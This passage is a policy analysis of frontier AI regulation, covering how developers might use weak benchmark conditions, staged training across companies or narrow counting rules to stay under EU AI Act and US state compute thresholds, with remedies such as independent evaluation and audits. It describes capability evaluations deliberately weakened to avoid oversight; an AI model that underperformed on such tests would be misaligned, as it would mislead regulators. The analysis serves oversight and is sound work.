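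A developer who makes a model look weak in one area runs some risk of discovery, though. An experienced tester would be suspicious of a model that scored very well in biology and chemistry but very badly on the related weapons questions. Developers also have reputations to protect, and some publish worrying test results about their own models. Commercial incentives are a reason to watch for low scores, but they don't show that anyone has lowered one to escape a law.

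### How a low score could help in the EU

The American state laws define a frontier model by its compute, so a low benchmark score can't take a model out of their scope. In the EU a low score could, because a provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk uses test results as part of its argument.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider sends its arguments along with its notification that the model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold. The arguments should include whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, the provider may send forecasts instead, for example from scaling laws. A forecast is even easier to skew than a result, because no one can test the finished model yet.

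The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it plans to reject them, it must first show the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the model loses its classification and the extra duties no longer apply to the provider.

The Commission's procedure limits how much a low score can help a provider. The Commission looks at more than scores, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods, as well as the tools it is likely to use. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 8 × 10^25 FLOP has a harder case to make than one at 1.1 × 10^25. Filing arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties, which apply until the Commission accepts the arguments. If the Commission later learns that it relied on incomplete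 or misleading information, it can reverse its decision.

The rule against relying on safeguards also affects test results. If a model scores low on dangerous questions because it has learned to refuse them, the low score reflects a safeguard and, by the Commission's own reasoning, shouldn't count. But the Commission has to find out why the score was low, which it can't do from the score alone.

The hardest cases for the Commission will probably involve models just above the threshold. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. A model trained on 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP may really be well behind the best models of 2026, which would give its provider a good case. But a provider that had chosen weak test conditions would submit a file that looked much the same.

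### Getting someone else to run the test

The main remedy is to stop the developer from controlling the test conditions. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the value of an outside tester and the limits of a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about risks, a second version of the model that METR describes as "railfree", and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

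METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July, sets the terms on which it can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity,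 which should make it harder for the provider to learn which questions they ask and prepare a model for those questions.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether that person or firm has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it could be awkward in practice because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the developers, as METR did.

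The Commission only began using its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations of models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

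The European Commission is also considering evaluators who would stay longer. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. One topic is what these evaluators may publish and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact it, which was the weak point in METR's arrangement with OpenAI. Long access would also help with the problem of test conditions, because evaluators could see which tools and settings the company's engineers use to get good results from the model.

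Another remedy is to require the developer to test properly. Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to using state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's abilities and to limiting the risk of under-elicitation. The European Commission refers to the same appendix when it explains how providers should take account of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools. A signatory would find it hard to justify testing such a model without tools.

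Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who sees the company's internal records could compare the settings behind a reassuring test result with those the company uses in its products. Whether auditors will do so depends on how much access they get and how well they understand the tests.

These remedies have a common weakness. The audits and the Code's elicitation commitments apply only to developers whose models are above a compute threshold.

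### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission's power to designate a model is meant to fill this gap. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. As Heim and Koessler summarise them, these include the model's capabilities, size, data, training compute, and kinds of input and output, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A widely used model could therefore be designated despite a low score. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, though it calls these views preliminary.

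The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give detailed new reasons.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold. The AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation ought to become public. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. In the note, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. If that account is right, the Commission is for now putting more effort into the compute threshold than into the rules for considering other factors.

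To use the power well, the Commission needs to know what smaller models can do. Tests have an advantage over compute here because anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it, while outsiders often can't calculate how much compute was used to train it. But the released version may refuse dangerous requests or lack tools that a skilled user would add, so testers may underestimate what the model can do. If a provider keeps its strongest model for internal use, outsiders can't test it at all.

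### Compute first, evaluations second

Heim and Koessler compare their two-step approach, with compute first and evaluations second, to the EU's Digital Services Act. Under the Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates. The number of users triggers the assessment but doesn't determine its result.

They put compute before evaluations partly because a good evaluation takes a lot of work and regulators can't run one on every model, while compute is easy to calculate and quickly rules out most models. The order also affects who controls the test. If a score triggered the duties, the developer would run the test before it had any duty to run it well and before a regulator had much reason to check. When compute triggers the duties, the test comes afterwards, and the developer has to answer for how it elicited the model's abilities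 and may have to let outsiders repeat the work. A low score can then reduce the developer's later duties, but it can't stop the regulator from getting involved.

The EU's procedure for contesting classification partly reverses this order by letting test results undo the effect of the compute threshold. This is less of a risk because the Commission also requires other evidence and keeps the duties in force until it decides.

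Regulators can also use training compute to check whether a benchmark score is suspiciously low. A model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP with current methods should do about as well as similar models. If it does far worse on one dangerous subject but about as well on everything else, the regulator knows which result to investigate. The comparison is crude because compute is a crude measure of capability, but it requires no cooperation from the developer beyond an honest compute figure.

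Some researchers would combine the two measures in a single figure called effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were additional operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Calculating effective compute requires measuring the model's performance, and if the measurement is a benchmark score, a developer can lower the effective compute by lowering the score.

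The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also see compute as a way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and benchmarks and expert testing as ways to find out what those models can do. They are less confident than Heim and Koessler that compute will keep working for this purpose. Developers now use compute in ways that some existing counting rules leave out, and if the counted share keeps shrinking, compute may stop being a good indicator even of which models are at the frontier.

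## What the law counts: fine-tuning, staged training and the choice of unit

If the law leaves part of the training out of its count, a developer can stay below a compute threshold without using any less compute. It could train a model to just under the threshold, call the remaining training "fine-tuning", and argue that fine-tuning is a separate activity. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos warned that President Biden's 2023 order might allow this, because it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and the three American states have since closed this route for a developer working alone, but they have done less to close it for two companies that each do part of the training.

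### What the EU adds up

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the detailed counting rules.

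The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that directly helps to change the parameters, at any stage of training. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A provider that merges several models, or starts from an existing one, also counts the compute used to produce those weights.

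The European Commission lets providers leave out some other work. Evaluations and red-teaming don't count because they only diagnose the model. Exploratory research and failed experiments don't count if they contribute only what the staff learned. Providers can also leave out generating public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, and training reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The most important exclusion for evasion is in distillation, where a provider that trains a student model on a teacher's private outputs counts the compute used to produce those outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher.

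The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after release. Work that someone else does on the provider's behalf also counts. This closes a gap that the recital's phrase "prior to deployment" could have left, since a provider might release a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then continue training it.

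Providers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware-based approach uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is now the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 200,000 hours of A100 time. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based approach counts operations from the model's design, for which many providers can use C = 6ND. Repeated data counts each time the model sees it. In another example, a developer showed its model 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

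The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. The choice of assumptions can easily change the estimate by 30%. In the A100 example, assuming 35% utilisation instead of 50% would lower the total by that much. But a provider can measure its own utilisation, and the Commission expects it to document its assumptions, so it would have trouble defending a guess chosen to lower the total.

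### What the American states add up

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, also reads this as a cumulative total. The same sentence appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

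None of the three definitions has anything like the Commission's annex. They don't mention synthetic data, discarded runs, teacher models or reward models, and they give no method or margin of error for the estimate. The total "shall include" the listed items, so the list may not be complete. For now, each developer has to decide what else to add.

This uncertainty can decide whether a run crosses a threshold. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token, so the chips do about 8ND operations instead of 6ND. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula would then take nearly 1.1 × 10^26 operations. In the EU, providers can ignore the repeated work. California's definition refers to the computing power used for training, which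 suggests that the repeated work should count, but a developer could point out that the standard formula leaves it out.

The American definitions are tighter in one respect. They cover "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer can't escape them by training with integers, whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their precision. Providers therefore can't lower their count by using less precise floating-point numbers, but the Commission doesn't expressly address integers.

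New York's amended RAISE Act also drops a rule on distillation. According to Cooley, the original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, as well as those above the compute threshold.

### Why counting pre-training is no longer enough

In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought regulators could count pre-training compute alone. Pre-training accounted for nearly all of a typical model's compute and gave the model most of its general abilities. Leaving out everything else also kept the count simple.

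The evidence available at the time mostly supported them. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with the models their developers started from. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute in every case. It could still raise test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks such as mathematics, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite research suggesting that it usually adjusts general abilities without adding much to them.

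Reinforcement learning has weakened this argument. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers have scaled it up greatly since 2024. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. A regulator who counted only pre-training would put the model below the American threshold, although its total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. The developer could also lower the counted figure by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

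The state legislatures were therefore right to name reinforcement learning in their definitions. The EU's position is less clear, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to produce attempts and only some of it to update parameters. The Commission's general rule for cumulative compute ought to include the attempts, since they contribute to the model's capabilities. But for models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is debatable whether producing attempts contributes directly, and the answer can determine whether a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it.

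### Adding compute through a second company

Pistillo and Villalobos give an example of the staged route. A developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer continues training the old model on general data instead. Each stage is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. Under all four laws, a developer that does both stages itself now has to add up the compute from both.

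In the EU, the rule is different when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. The European Commission presumes that the modifying company becomes the provider of the resulting model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that lets most companies fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

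If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company then adds 30%, or 2.7 × 10^24, the total is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The second company doesn't become the provider, because it added less than one third of the original compute (3 × 10^24). The first company isn't responsible for the extra training, because it neither did that training nor had it done on its behalf. Under the guidelines, neither company has to notify the Commission.

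Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines doesn't apply to this example. It treats a modified model as having systemic risk if the original was already classified that way and the modifier has exceeded the one-third threshold. Here the original model was below 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier stayed below a third.

Small changes to the example give very different results:

| Original compute (FLOP) | Added by a second company | Total | Does the second company become the provider? |
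|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 (30%) | 1.17 × 10^25 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.15 × 10^24 (35%) | About 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes, and it must notify the Commission |
| 9 × 10^24, but the second company can't find this out | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 (32%) | 5.0 × 10^25 | No |

In the 35% case, the second company becomes a provider and must count the compute used to train the weights it started from, which takes it over the threshold. If it does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual limit with a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the company's 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP is about eighty times that. The first company can keep this lower limit from applying by disclosing the original compute, so two companies hoping to use the staged route have a reason to share information.

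The bottom row is more worrying because the original model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, took about as much compute to train as Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download. Another company could continue training such a model with more compute than the EU threshold and still not become its provider. The original provider has duties for its own model, but the Commission doesn't expect it to answer for everything others do with the weights.

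Models that start below the threshold gain little from this route. One extension can bring total training compute to just under 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering the threshold. Under either version of the Chinchilla formula, that lowers reducible loss by 4% or 5% compared with stopping at 10^25. In theory, several companies could take turns extending a model, and eight successive extensions of almost a third each would raise the total nearly tenfold. The guidelines don't specify how to treat such a chain, but it would be hard to find eight independent companies with the money and skill to carry it out.

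The Commission also has ways to respond. It treats the one-third figure as indicative, and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It can look at who controls the weights to decide whether the second company is really working for the first. It could also designate the model. The guidelines can't change the AI Act, which bases its presumption on the compute used to train the model, no matter how many companies supplied it. But the Commission would first have to find out that the model exists, and neither company has been told to report it.

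The equivalent case under American state law is a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that a second company extends by 30%. The total is 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result seems to fit the definition of a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. The second company can reasonably argue that it used only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, though a court might disagree because the definition of a frontier model includes the original run.

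The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 omits the words about what the person has used and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A regulator could more easily apply that wording to the second company. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same compute count in the enacted law.

New York and Illinois also guard against planned splitting by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so two partners who agree to divide the training could count as one developer. SB 53's own definitions contain nothing similar. The New York and Illinois wording wouldn't cover a company that downloads and extends an open model without any agreement with the original developer.

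### How much added training should matter

The EU could close its gap by making the second company the provider whenever its training takes the total over 10^25 FLOP. But a small firm might then take on the full systemic-risk duties by adding 1% more training to a model already just below the threshold. Preventing this would require a minimum amount of added training, and it is hard to say what that should be.

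Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that, under President Biden's order, fine-tuning should count toward the 10^26 threshold only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because they calculated that fine-tuning improves a model's pre-training performance by a significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute.

The figure of 14.4% can be reproduced by assuming that the model's total loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). A 2% fall in loss then needs

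(1/0.98)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. But in the Chinchilla formula, only the reducible loss falls in this way, while E stays the same. Suppose that E is 1.69 and the model's loss is 2.0. Its reducible loss is then 0.31. Taking 2% off the total means removing 0.04, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.27. The compute needed is

(0.31/0.27)^(1/0.15) ≈ 2.5

times the original. That is an increase of about 150%, roughly ten times the published figure. An increase of 15% would lower the total loss by only about 0.3%.

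The difference is even larger near the thresholds, where less reducible loss remains. With the original Chinchilla constants, a well-balanced model at 10^25 FLOP has a loss of about 1.84, and lowering that by 2% would take between six and seven times the compute. The 14.4% figure would be correct for a 2% fall in reducible loss, but then it is unclear why fine-tuning should begin to matter at 2%.

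The corrected calculation doesn't imply that the minimum should be 150%. The formula describes further training on the same kind of data, but developers choose fine-tuning data to improve particular skills. The Minerva models, for example, became much better at mathematics with less than 10% extra compute. A scaling law can't show where such gains become dangerous, so any percentage is a practical compromise.

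The Commission's one-third threshold is also a compromise. According to the guidelines, the Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but they include no calculation or experiment to support that expectation. The Commission chose a percentage because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to process in a larger model, so a fixed amount would have been harsher on people who modify large models.

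California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. A copy with less fine-tuning would have been only a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy or one combined with other software.

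SB 1047's rule would not have caught the staged route from below the threshold either, because it applied only to fine-tuning of models that were already covered. But a fixed amount works better than a percentage when the original model took a very large amount of compute. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, a one-third rule lets another company add 1.6 × 10^26 without becoming responsible, while SB 1047 would have made it responsible at 3 × 10^25.

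A combination of rules would probably work best for the EU. The Commission could keep the one-third rule for ordinary fine-tuning but also make a modifier responsible if it adds more than a fixed amount, such as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The exact figure would need study. Few small companies use that much compute on fine-tuning, since it would take about three hundred A100s running at full speed for a year.

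The Commission has already shown that it will change numbers in its guidelines when the evidence suggests it should. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the spring 2025 working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP as the point where a model counts as general-purpose, and by July the Commission had raised this to 10^23 in the final version.

### Runs, models, families and companies

These difficulties come partly from the choice of unit. A law can count compute by training run, model, family of related models or company.

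Counting compute by training run would be the easiest rule to evade. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the weights and begin a second run from them. All four laws count by model, which prevents this because both runs produce the same model.

A developer can still split its work between related models. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then makes five specialised versions with another 1.5 × 10^25 each. Including the base model, each version took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, while the whole project took 1.55 × 10^26. Each version may be weaker than a single model trained with all that compute, but together they could cover the same range of tasks.

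The European Commission's definition comes close to covering a family of models, because it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. But it is unclear whether the compute for all five versions should be added together, since training the coding version does not improve the biology version. If the provider later merged the versions' weights, the Commission's rules would clearly count all of that compute.

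*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of single models, because related models often behave alike and testing each one separately would be wasteful. It does not specify how this would work. A regulator would have to decide how much shared training puts two models in the same family, and a developer could try to keep its models just different enough to count as separate.

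Counting by company removes most of these arguments. Under entity-based regulation, once a company reaches a certain size, measured for example by its spending on AI development, it takes on duties that apply to the company as a whole and extend to all its advanced models. Dividing the work between runs or models then gains the company nothing. It could still divide the work between subsidiaries or partners, so the law also has to define which of them count as the same company.

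Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that the entities can't avoid a threshold by dividing training among themselves. The American laws add together the revenue of all affiliates when deciding whether a frontier developer is "large", but their compute definitions don't mention affiliates. In California, a parent company might therefore divide a model's training between two subsidiaries and argue that neither exceeded the compute threshold. That argument would be weaker in New York and Illinois, where the subsidiaries would probably count as acting in concert.

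The revenue test mainly protects small companies. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators raised the cutoff from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

But revenue is a poor guide to how powerful a company's models are. An AI laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. It would escape the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Development spending would identify such a company sooner, and auditors could check that spending against invoices for chips or cloud services.

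It also matters whether a law requires a model to meet all of its tests or only one. Apart from distilled models, the original RAISE Act covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A developer could escape by staying below either figure, and falling prices would have made that easier. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run, a model could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching the cost threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend instead that crossing either threshold be enough. They point out that developers can trade money for compute, because human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot.

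Most of their other accounting principles would lead to a fuller count than the Commission's. They would include teacher models and discarded branches of development, because a developer who can exclude an activity has a reason to move work into it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety training doesn't push a model over a threshold. Developers would have to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Regulators would update the rules perhaps every three or six months.

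Casper and colleagues are more lenient about open models. Under their proposal, a developer that downloads one for free wouldn't count the compute used to train it, partly because that figure is often impossible to find. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained model and start counting again from zero. But an unrelated company could still take an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, train it further, and count only the compute it added. The EU's rule on existing weights handles this case better, but only if the company becomes a provider.

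Of these units, the company protects best against splitting, provided the law defines it to include affiliates and formal partners. It also places little burden on most small developers, as long as the size threshold is high enough. But a small firm that joins a larger partner's project might inherit duties it lacks the resources to meet. A law could avoid this by placing the duties on the partner that controls the weights.

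A company-based law can miss a small, unconnected firm that starts from a strong open model, so legislators also need to keep a compute threshold for individual models. The American laws already apply lighter duties to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. In Europe, a small company that modifies a model with systemic risk and exceeds the one-third limit has to meet the same systemic-risk duties as the largest providers. An arrangement similar to the American one would make it easier to hold modifiers responsible there.

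### The counting rules side by side

The three states count compute the same way, so they share a column. "Not stated" means the definition doesn't mention the activity, leaving open whether a regulator or court would include it.

| Activity | EU AI Act and guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted, including after release | Counted |
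| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not stated |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not stated |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Not stated; New York removed its separate rule on distilled models |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Not stated |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted if only people learn from them | Not stated |
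| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not counted | Not stated |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not counted | Not stated |
| Compute behind weights from another company | Counted if the modifier becomes the provider | Counted toward the model, but perhaps not toward the second company |
| Further training by an independent company | Makes it the provider above one third of the original compute | Unclear; Illinois's wording is the easiest to apply to the second company |
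| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not stated |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | Not stated |

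## How better algorithms and post-training lift models that stay below the line

Even if a law counted every operation correctly, its threshold would become less effective over time, because developers need less training compute each year to reach a given capability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, but better training data also contributes and may contribute more, according to Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Published estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to about 60. A threshold can go a couple of years without revision at the lowest estimate, but is out of date within months at the highest.

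### How researchers estimate the speed

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and compared how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" numbers that grow every year:

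N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which new methods make better use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. Ho and colleagues' preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, compute efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

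This estimate covers only pre-training. It is also well known but uncertain, because compute and methods improved together over those years and their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which isn't true. A critic has argued that the real rate could be up to nine times slower, and one of the paper's authors, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

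A newer estimate uses capability instead of text prediction. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, S, and assumed that

S = k × ln C + b

where k is how much extra compute C helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since Meta trained each family with one set of methods. They could do this for only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly fall in the logarithm of the compute needed:

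e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed fell about sixfold a year. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times, mostly because k differs among the three model families. The Llama 2 models imply about 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and the researchers don't know why.

The highest of the well-known estimates, from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, instead measures how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with the least compute at the time of their release, then fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median slope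 is a 16-fold improvement per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

The slopes behind these figures range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Some of that spread is plainly noise. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, which is too soon for a tenfold improvement in methods. The procedure uses the lowest compute estimate at each level, so an estimate that is too low will often be selected. Recent models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, and Scher credits reasoning models with their score at the highest effort, although that uses more compute for every answer.

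Scher knows about these problems, and when he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the median stayed at 16. He also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to an efficiency gain of 40 times a year. His overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

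DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter who considered the method unreliable made nearly the same forecast, 3 × 10^23. Both forecasts came due on 29 September 2026, and checking them would be a better test than further argument about the slopes.

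| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only, judged by text prediction | About 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out distilled ones | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with a known capability, including distilled models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |
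| Epoch AI newsletter | The writer's judgement of all training, after reviewing the others | About 10× | 2× to 50× |

Much of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from what each estimate includes. For a compute threshold, the catch-up rate is often the relevant one, because a regulator wants to know how soon a capability that first appeared above the line will be available below it, and doesn't much care whether the later developer learned from the earlier model.

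### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The compute it will need later depends on the rate:

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
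| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, the EU's threshold would still just cover this capability two years from now, but not if the factor is 6. The 2024 estimate's own confidence interval includes both outcomes, since it puts the compute needed after two years anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

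The bottom row is hard to believe. It would put one of today's most compute-intensive capabilities below 10^23 FLOP, roughly where the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, in under two years. Ho and colleagues gave reason for caution in 2024. Their trend, extended over nine years, implied a gain of about 22,000 times, but they never saw a gain even half that size between actual models, and they did not claim that developers could match very large models with extremely small ones. A rate measured over a few months may reflect a few lucky or well-copied models and may not continue.

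If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the best model that a developer can train just below 10^26 FLOP in two years will match one that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will match one that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10.

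The large gains came from the change of architecture. Before 2017, developers mostly used recurrent designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. They then moved to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and added gains reported by others, they could explain a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency since the LSTM. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data for a factor of 3.7. Together, those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

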